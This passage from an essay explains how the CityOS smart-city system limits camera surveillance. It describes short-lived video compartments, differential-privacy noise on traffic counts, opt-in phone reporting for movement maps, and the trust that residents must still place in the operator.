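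The warning software receives live video and needs some history, because one frame cannot show that a lorry is about to hit somebody. Suppose it needs the last ten seconds and the system allows no compartment to last longer than two minutes. Shortly before the two minutes are up, the computer starts a second compartment and feeds it the same video. When the second has ten seconds of history, it takes over, and the computer destroys the first with everything in it. The software runs without a break but never has access to video more than two minutes old. It sends warnings by short-range radio to nearby devices, and nothing goes to a central store.

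The traffic counter may cover hours or months, but it releases only totals, and the computer adds random noise to each one. This method, called differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any published figure can reveal about whether a particular person is in the data. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference one person could make to a total. That difference is hard to work out because the computer may lose track of a pedestrian behind a bus and count her again as someone new. When Cavicchioli and colleagues tested their tracking software on four videos, it gave 56.5 per cent of people a single identity, but it gave one person nine.

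They therefore assume that one person can add up to nine to a count. A more cautious assumption is that one person could account for the whole count, up to a maximum of, say, 100. Suppose 60 people cross in five minutes, and the operator sets the typical size of the noise at twice the most one person could add. Under the first assumption, the noise is typically about 18, and the published figure might be 50 or 75. Under the cautious one, the noise is about 200, which makes the figure useless. The first assumption holds only if the tracker never does worse on a real street than it did in those four videos.

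The map of movements between neighbourhoods is the most dangerous of the three services. A junction broadcasts a request, and phones with the CityOS app keep their own record of when they entered and left the area, so the city's computers do not follow anyone. The phones send encrypted reports, and a secure system combines them and adds noise before the city sees any figures. Each phone has a privacy budget for a set period and stops contributing when the budget is used up.

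This last part brings back a kind of consent that would satisfy most of Simmons's conditions. People appear on the map only if they have installed the app, and they can refuse by doing nothing and lose nothing by refusing. The other two services do not offer that choice. A pedestrian cannot withdraw from the traffic count, though the app can show her how much privacy she has lost to it. The argument is that she doesn't need to, because the figures would look almost the same without her.

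People still have to trust the operator. Each junction's computer handles raw video, and if one city department runs them all, only a rule stops it from combining the feeds. Cavicchioli and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assume that most nearby phones will not collect the short-range broadcasts and pass them on, and they suggest regulation to stop companies from doing so. They place broad government surveillance outside the system's scope, including cases where a government compels access to many junctions. A woman who fears her own government would therefore have to rely on the law, as she does now. She also could not tell by looking at a camera on a pole whether CityOS or other software was running behind it.

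CityOS also prevents what police most want from a network, which is a record of where a certain car was on a given day. A city could use the system for traffic lights, parking and pedestrian safety with little need to ask residents' permission, but if it also wanted searchable plate records, it would have to justify them separately.
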